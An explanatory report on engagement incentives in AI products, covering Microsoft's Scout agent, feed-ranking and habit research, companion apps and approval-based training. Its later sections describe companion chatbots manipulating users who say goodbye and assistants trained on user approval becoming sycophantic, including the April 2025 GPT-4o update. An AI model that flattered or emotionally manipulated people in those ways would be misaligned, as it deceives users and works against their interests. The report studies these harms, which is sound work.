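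Microsoft also reports measures of benefit. It told investors that user satisfaction had doubled over three quarters and that a trial at NHS England had saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. Satisfaction and time saved are better goals than daily use, because late-night alerts are unlikely to improve them. But they wouldn't reveal dependence, since Helen could be delighted with Scout, save 43 minutes a day, and still be unable to chase a late payer without it.

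For an always-on agent, the number of automated tasks may be a better measure of dependence than the number of daily users. Scout can keep drafting reminders while a user is on vacation, and a count of automated tasks includes this work that the user has handed over. The count is a rough guide at best, since some of those tasks will be ones the user could easily take back or never did.

Pushing a product at people doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and Word, and new laptops came with a Copilot key. Digital Trends describes how Microsoft then retreated, letting Office users hide the floating Copilot button. If Microsoft could create dependence at will, this push would presumably have been more successful.

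### Advertising and attention

LinkedIn shows how Microsoft's aim can change with the source of revenue. On the October call, Nadella presented a 15% rise in the time people spent viewing content in LinkedIn's feed as good news. LinkedIn sells advertising, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the press release for the same quarter, reports a 12% rise in search and advertising revenue. When Microsoft defended Scout, it said that more screen time was not the goal. The two statements are compatible because extra minutes in a feed can bring in advertising money, while extra minutes spent supervising an agent mostly make the agent less attractive to an employer.

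A company that puts advertising in its assistant has the same incentive as LinkedIn to hold users' attention, because an extra minute of conversation could bring in more money. Battelle Media had this worry about OpenAI. Rules about what advertisers may influence or see would help with other problems, such as biased answers and loss of privacy, but would not remove this incentive. To weaken it, a company would have to change its product teams' goals, for instance by not setting targets for time spent.

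MediaPost's idea of "addiction" as an advertising metric would work differently from time spent in a feed. A background agent gives advertisers little attention to buy, so they would most likely pay for a place among the products it recommends or a commission on what it purchases. They would want to know how many purchases go through the agent and how often people accept its choice, and both numbers can be high without anyone craving the product. The most valuable customer would be one who overrelied on the agent, letting it choose and never checking.

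### Whether lock-in is the only way to make AI pay

Walker argued in Kotaku that AI companies can recoup their enormous spending only by hooking an audience "to the point of no return" and then charging it massive prices, or by selling its private data to advertisers. If he were right, some version of "make people addicted" would be a financial necessity, regardless of what Nadella told his staff.

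He overlooks the ordinary alternative of selling computing and software for more than they cost. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, brought in more than $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June, up 41% from the year before. Serving costs can also fall. Microsoft said in July that its systems could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year. If *c* in the formulas falls far enough, a provider can make money at prices customers would pay even if they were free to leave.

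Microsoft doesn't need its AI spending to pay off quickly. In the quarter to September, it had $45.2 billion of capital expenditures and still reported $18.6 billion in free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment. Much of that cash comes from older products, so it doesn't prove the AI spending will pay for itself.

Walker's argument about price increases is stronger. He noted that tools for programmers, including Copilot, had suddenly become much more expensive, and GitHub's move to usage billing fits the pattern he describes of winning users first and charging them more later. Microsoft says that GitHub Copilot's business seats kept growing after the change and that the credits consumed by GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled by October. Programmers would have behaved this way whether they found the tool worth the new price or could no longer work without it. Lock-in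 could therefore be one way to recoup the investment, but usage figures alone can't show how much Microsoft relies on it.

The usual answer to Walker is that businesses are harder to trap than people scrolling through a feed, because they see a bill and can cancel. Some evidence supports this. More than nine in ten of Microsoft's commercial seats still had no paid Copilot license in July, and Hood said in October that she expected office customers to take up usage pricing more slowly than programmers had. Customers may also drop agents for reasons unrelated to price. The research firm Gartner, cited by IDM, predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after something has gone wrong.

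The right to cancel protects a firm best in the early months, while its staff can still do the work themselves. Helen's employer may not discover that she no longer keeps track of the accounts until it tries to cancel, and may then renew a product it wouldn't buy if it were starting over.

Usage billing could make this worse by changing who decides whether to keep Scout. Nadella told investors that IT departments typically pay for the subscription, while metered work creates demand that the business itself funds. If Helen's department pays for Scout out of its own budget, the people who have handed their work over to it will decide whether to keep it.

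## How social media feeds hold attention

Writers who compared the Scout plan with social media mostly assumed readers knew how a feed keeps people scrolling. The usual account describes a loop in which a cue brings someone to an app, an easy action follows, the reward is unpredictable, and the app uses a record of what the person did to make the next visit more appealing. Experiments provide good evidence about ranking and habit, but the claims about unpredictable rewards come mainly from product designers.

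### The loop as designers describe it

In *Hooked*, Eyal and Hoover describe a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. After enough cycles, a product should achieve "unprompted user engagement", meaning people come back without an alert or advertisement.

At first the trigger comes from outside, such as an email or an icon on a phone. With repetition, a feeling such as boredom can become the trigger, so that a person opens the app before deciding to. Designers make the action that follows the trigger as easy as they can, ideally a single tap.

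In *The Hooked Model*, a post on his website Nir and Far, Eyal uses a refrigerator to explain variable rewards. People don't keep opening the door to see the light come on, because it always does, but they would keep opening it if a different treat appeared each time. His online example is a woman named Barbra who clicks on a photo in Facebook, lands on the picture-sharing site Pinterest, and spends 45 minutes looking at a mix of dull and delightful pictures.

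Barbra then saves the pictures she likes. Eyal calls this investment because it improves the service for her next visit. She now has a collection, and the site has more data on her taste. Users also invest when they learn a product's features or state their preferences.

Eyal based the model on his observations of hundreds of companies and his reading in psychology. He compared successful products with failures, but this comparison cannot show how much each part of the loop contributes. The loop can also support healthy habits, as in his example of Fitbod, an app that gets people to exercise.

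### Infinite scroll, autoplay and ranking

On older web pages, readers had to click at the bottom to see more, which gave them a chance to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Both features make continuing the default, so users have to decide to stop.

Ranking determines what fills the endless page. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, such as whether the user would reply, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A simplified version with two kinds of response would be:

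score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's vacation photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. The formula gives angry replies the same weight as friendly ones, so an infuriating political post with a 2% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply scores 0.82 and goes higher in the feed.

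The feed then uses the user's response to make its next prediction. Barbra had to save pictures for Pinterest to learn her taste, but a feed can learn from where she pauses, so she makes the investment without knowing it.

Ranking considerably affects how long people stay. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on customizable feeds, reports that when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

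Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the platform's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised a survey measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

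Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. They used this to explain an asymmetry in political opinions, but it could also be one reason for the similar asymmetry in engagement.

These experiments changed the order and selection of posts. They can't show how much infinite scroll or autoplay adds.

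### How past use raises present use

Economists treat a habit as a stock of past use that fades over time but is topped up by new use:

S(t+1) = r × (S(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is use in period t, S(t) is the stock at the start of that period, and r is the share that carries over to the next period. A person wants to use the product more now when the stock is larger.

Suppose Helen, the credit controller, installs a video app on her own phone. Planning ahead, she would choose to watch for 40 minutes a day. Once the app is open, temptation adds another 20. Economists call this gap between planned and actual use a self-control problem. Assume that r is 0.3, each period lasts three weeks, and each minute of stock adds one minute of daily use.

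| Period | Stock | Actual daily use | Daily use without temptation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 88.8 | 59.2 | 29.6 |
| Long run | 45 | 105 | 70 | 35 |

In period 2 her stock is 0.3 × (0 + 60) = 18, so she watches for 60 + 18 = 78 minutes. In period 3 her stock is 0.3 × (18 + 78) = 28.8. The temptation doesn't grow, but it eventually adds 35 minutes a day instead of 20 because the extra viewing in each period strengthens her habit in the next.

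Even without temptation, her use would have grown from 40 minutes to 70. That growth isn't necessarily bad for her, since she may have found more that she likes.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott (then at Microsoft Research), Gentzkow and Song used this model to interpret an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time.

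To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If past use did not affect later use, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

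To measure self-control problems, researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. Nobody was paid to use the tool, but app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they were content with their screen time.

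People in the control group also underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded everyone of their recent figures.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the 24 minutes a day that the limits cut in the first three weeks, because the estimate includes the long-run build-up of habit. In Helen's example, that build-up turned 20 minutes of temptation into 35, a multiplier of 1.75. The researchers' estimates (r of about 0.3, and 1.15 minutes of use for each minute of stock) imply a multiplier of just under 2.

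The 31% figure therefore depends on both the model and the experiment. Some of the researchers' choices, such as assuming that the limits removed all temptation, probably make it too low. But people got help setting the limits during the surveys, and the effect would probably have been smaller without it. People also spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on their phones, so the effect on total screen time was smaller.

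The experiment also can't show how much of the overuse comes from design. It measures how far people exceeded their own planned use, whether the cause was an algorithm, autoplay or boredom. The apps it covered included a web browser, which has no engagement-ranked feed of its own.

### Whether people want what the ranking shows them

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking more directly. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

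Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were also much angrier. Since Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, these results count against the claim that feeds simply give people what they want. They also count just as much against the claim that feeds mostly show people things they dislike.

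When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed was less angry and less partisan. The drawback was that the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

A more recent study measured values instead of preferences. Ziv Epstein and his colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the users' feeds, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. This is less direct evidence of unwanted content than Milli's survey, because people sometimes want to read things they disagree with.

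In the fall of 2024, researchers led by William Brady built feeds on the social network Bluesky and assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the presidential election, and nearly 80% more after it. How much users posted, liked or shared did not differ significantly between feeds. After the election, users whose feed played down extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed.

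The largest of these experiments suggests that a platform can change what it promotes without greatly reducing the time people spend on it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Five alternative algorithms promoted material such as constructive posts or credible news. On average, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most of the algorithms started from posts that the platforms had already selected. A platform that abandoned engagement ranking altogether might therefore see a larger change.

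### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, does not list social media addiction as a disorder. It does recognize gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, and the World Health Organization lists gaming disorder, so the idea of addiction without a drug has precedent in medicine. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) acknowledge that the definition is contested and use an economic one, in which addiction is habit formation combined with self-control problems.

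This definition makes addiction measurable, but it also covers much milder cases than a psychiatrist would diagnose. Someone who watches ten minutes more than she planned, and whose viewing today makes her want more tomorrow, is slightly addicted in this sense. Questionnaires can be even broader. In the same sample, 84% of people often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, but the signs included checking one's phone immediately on waking, which could be just a habit by the definitions used for Helen's work.

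"Compulsive use" describes what the limit experiment found better than "addiction" does, and the amount varied widely among participants. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It would be odd to call the first group addicts. The word may be fair for some of the second group, though the experiment included no clinical diagnosis.

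The average harm to adults appears small. Participants who were paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change detectably. In a 2025 study cited in the brief, people who left Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks gained about 0.05 standard deviations. Changing the ranking had no detectable effect on well-being in either Gauthier's or Stray's experiment.

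Allcott and colleagues point out that the average effect of 0.09, though small, is still roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. They put the annual loss from overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, but they also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its users, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off with it. The experiment covered only adults, with an average age of 34, so it does not settle the question for teenagers. Courts can also act without a diagnosis, as in March 2026, when jurors in Los Angeles held Meta and Google liable for negligent platform design.

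### How much of the loop Scout has

Investment is the part of Eyal's model with the clearest counterpart in Scout. Users can write their own skills, and Autopilot, Scout's successor, has a memory and a goal that the user sets. If Helen writes a skill for chasing late payers, Scout becomes more useful to her the next day, much as Barbra's saved pictures improved Pinterest. The leaked plan aimed to create daily dependence through skills and tools, which closely fits Eyal's description of investment.

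Scout also has cues and easy actions. It can flag a stalled decision unprompted, and Helen can hand over a task by typing a message in Teams. But a flag about a real deadline differs from an alert meant to bring her back to an app. Outsiders can't tell how often Scout interrupts people, or whether Microsoft adjusts the timing to increase use.

Infinite scroll has no obvious equivalent in Scout, because a task such as booking a meeting ends. Autoplay is a closer match, because an always-on agent also continues without a new decision from its user. Unlike autoplay, however, Scout doesn't need the user to keep watching and can work after she has gone home.

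Nothing in the published extracts suggests that the team planned unpredictable rewards. Agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next, which Kaul compared to a slot machine, but for a company selling office software this inconsistency is a defect to fix. Scout also has no documented equivalent of engagement ranking. It does have to choose which emails and decisions to bring to Helen's attention, and Microsoft has not disclosed whether usage data influence those choices.

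Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether people choosing in advance would prefer not to have them. Microsoft could test this with Scout by letting a random group of users set limits the day before, such as no messages after six in the evening. If many of them used the limits and would pay to keep them, that would be evidence of compulsive use. If few did, users could still be dependent on Scout, because people seldom want to lock themselves out of a tool they need for work.

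## How companion apps keep users talking

A companion app is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, partner or character to talk to. It has to hold people's attention through conversation because it has no feed to rank or next video to play. Popular companion apps give the chatbot a lasting personality, store what users tell it, and have it profess affection. They also send unprompted messages and reply to goodbyes in ways that make leaving awkward. Experiments show that some of those replies keep people in a chat longer. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier over months is weaker.

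### A character that remembers and writes first

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. The researchers followed a script on factory-reset phones, setting up an account, trying the free features and then buying a subscription. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send.

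Nearly a third of the 575 notes were about design features that made the character seem human. Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities. Replika keeps a "diary" of what its character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, which gives the user something to ask about when they return.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that companion apps usually store different details than work tools do, such as birthdays and the names of relatives, because their purpose is to build rapport. Stored details also resemble what Eyal calls investment, because a user who switched apps would have to provide them again. When a researcher clicked to see the "memories" Paradot had created, the app showed a pitch for a paid upgrade.

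The characters expressed closeness and longing almost from the first conversation. Linky, Paradot and Replika also turn the relationship into a game, with levels that unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for enabling notifications, and three of the apps reward the first visit of each day.

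When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was mildly reproachful, but its character walked away. These were single messages to new accounts, and the audit did not test how such messages affect users.

### What happens after a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how often apps resist a goodbye and whether resisting works. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share passed half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say they are leaving.

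For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues collected six apps' replies to goodbyes, 200 from each app. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o in place of a human user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded the replies.

Five of the apps answered goodbyes with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did it, so a companion app can evidently operate without it. The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), role-played physical restraint (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). Some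 replies used more than one tactic.

A companion app can prolong a conversation by hinting at something it hasn't yet said. Suppose that at half past ten Helen tells Jonas, a character in the companion app on her phone, that she is going to bed. Jonas wishes her good night, but adds that something she mentioned about her sister last week has suddenly made sense. The app has used its memory of an earlier conversation to make her curious, so she asks what he means. Jonas says vaguely that she sounds happier when she talks about her sister, then asks about their childhood. Helen answers because ignoring the question would feel rude, and says good night again at ten to eleven.

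De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie. Participants then chose a farewell from a list and were randomly given either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did next and the results of a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

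| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something missed | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Character would suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, looks large because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the chat.

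Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which fits people briefly telling the chatbot off. In 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person told a Jessie chatbot that claimed to exist only for its user, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

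The goodbyes in the experiment were artificial because the software notified participants that their time was up, supplied the farewell message and prompted them to wait for the answer. People with their own reason to leave might behave differently. The experiment also didn't track whether participants came back the next day.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. It also carries little commercial risk. Messages that used restraint, suffering or pressure to answer all made people want to quit more, but the hint did not, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that removed only the messages that drove users away would therefore keep the hint.

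This evidence doesn't show whether developers asked for these replies or the replies emerged from training, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

The best-known trial of emotional reliance on a chatbot used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use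 that does harm.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Participants used the expressive voice longest, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but it didn't make them more dependent.

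Participants who used ChatGPT more each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so this result doesn't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened during the month. For example, a man whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also spend his evenings with ChatGPT. He would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had no effect on him or helped him.

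Heavy emotional use is rare. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over all users could hide serious problems among a few of them.

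*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, in which the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make the chatbot act more or less eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of five versions, from cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks.

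People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. People with a warmer version also became more attached to it. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people with a colder version.

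Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one would produce one additional case. This is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, because the study assigned the chatbots at random. But "wanting" meant sadness at parting, which does not amount to compulsive use.

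The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed Character.AI users for about a year, with 1,182 people surveyed at the start and 439 at the end. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the end reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The study was not an experiment, and it measured all three in the same final survey, so it can't establish which came first.

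About a quarter of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI altogether, so an app that is good at prolonging a single conversation can still lose the user within a year.

### Relief, and attachments people value

Companion apps may also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), co-written by De Freitas, proposes that they do this mainly by making people feel heard, more than by conversing competently. De Freitas and colleagues cite that paper as showing that the relief is real, so the researcher behind the farewell study does not oppose these apps in general.

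Trials lasting several weeks have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of chatting with 21 days of word games and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after that trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

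The relief may be real but brief. In Kirk's trial, the warmer chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones did, but that benefit shrank over the month.

Some people want to form an attachment to a companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, found that users valued companions for confiding, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships. Some also described companions replacing other people, and said they were distressed when a company changed a character's memory or availability. The paper recommends preserving the connections people value while letting users inspect, move, pause or end the relationship.

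This is a more sensible standard than trying to prevent attachment. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships too, while attachment deepens. They worried that people felt less understood by the chatbot as their attachment to it grew. But 45% of their participants came to like the chatbot more as they came to want it more, and it is hard to see what those people need protecting from, provided they can leave when they choose.

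### What a work agent could borrow

Guilt, suffering and physical restraint only make sense coming from a character that the user treats as having feelings. If Scout begged Helen not to log off, she would probably report it as a fault. Autopilot has a name and a role, but its persona is much less developed than that of a Replika character with a diary.

The hint could work even if the user has no bond with the agent. An agent might tell Helen at half past five that there is one more thing about an overdue invoice. Whether this is manipulation depends on the invoice. If the customer is about to go bankrupt, she will be glad to know, but if the news could have waited until morning, the agent has made her miss her train needlessly. Microsoft has less reason than a companion app to keep her talking, however, because it charges for Autopilot's work and not for her attention.

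Like companion apps, Scout has memory and contacts users unprompted. Memory alone seems to have little effect on emotional attachment. Participants in Kirk's trial easily noticed when a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but its memory did little to change how attached they felt to it. A work agent's memory is more likely to make it hard for users to switch to another agent than to make them fond of it.

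No published reporting on the leaked plan, including Landymore's article, describes Scout professing affection, flattering users or resisting when they say goodbye. This is only mildly reassuring, because no one has published an audit of Scout's replies like the one of companion apps.

An AI assistant may affect people's social lives even if it isn't designed to befriend them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect that was still present two weeks after the experiment. That group also saw more people in person, and its working hours didn't change detectably. Some participants said they had asked friends,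 relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The result is not conclusive. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), and everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would find that hardest. The study tested chatbots, not always-on agents. But it is the closest evidence available for someone like Helen, who may once have asked the colleague at the next desk which customers were in trouble.

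## How training on user approval changes an assistant's answers

A chatbot can learn to flatter its users or hide its mistakes even if nobody at the company asked for that. Most assistants are trained partly by software that scores their answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. If the score partly reflects what users like, or what brings them back, a commercial target can shape the answers. This may explain some of the clingy replies that companion apps give when users say goodbye.

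The best-studied result is sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users too readily.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The company starts with a model that can already hold a conversation and collects people's reactions to its answers, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a follow-up message. Few answers get any reaction, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what reaction an answer would get. The assistant then writes practice answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

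Pushed too far, this produces odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes:

average predicted reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have shifted. A larger β increases the penalty for each shift.

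The reward itself often combines several scores. A simple version is:

reward = quality + w × chance of approval

Suppose Helen asks an assistant to check a letter threatening a customer with legal action over an unpaid invoice. An accurate answer points out that the invoice isn't due until Friday. It scores 0.9 for quality but has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up, because Helen wanted to send the letter before lunch. A flattering answer calls the letter firm and professional. It scores 0.6 for quality and has an 80% chance of a thumbs-up. Before training, the model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time.

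| Weight on approval (w) | Reward, accurate answer | Reward, flattering answer | Flattering share after training, β = 0.1 | Flattering share after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 3% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 65% | 27% |

The preferred answer changes when the weight on approval passes 0.6. The last two columns assume that training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty. Training then multiplies the starting odds of flattery by e^(difference in reward ÷ β). A strong penalty limits this change but doesn't reverse its direction.

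This can happen even if Helen isn't vain. She gives her thumbs-up when she reads the answer, and by the time the customer complains two days later, the rating is already in the training data.

### What Meta got by training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

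The researchers then trained three versions of a model, changing only the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. But the loss of helpfulness is considerable, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

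The "bye" column shows a common problem with training on a proxy. People often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the model trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving do nearly the opposite. Training for approval can therefore make a chatbot worse at prolonging conversations, even when the approval signal correlates with retention.

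### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, and it finished about 24 hours later.

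In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

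This resembles the flip in Helen's example, where adding weight to approval has the same effect as removing weight from quality. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy for two reasons. Its standard evaluations covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, but its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users receive different versions, and those users liked the update. The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied on largely the same evidence, what users liked, so the test was poorly suited to detecting a problem that users liked. A few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good user results, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

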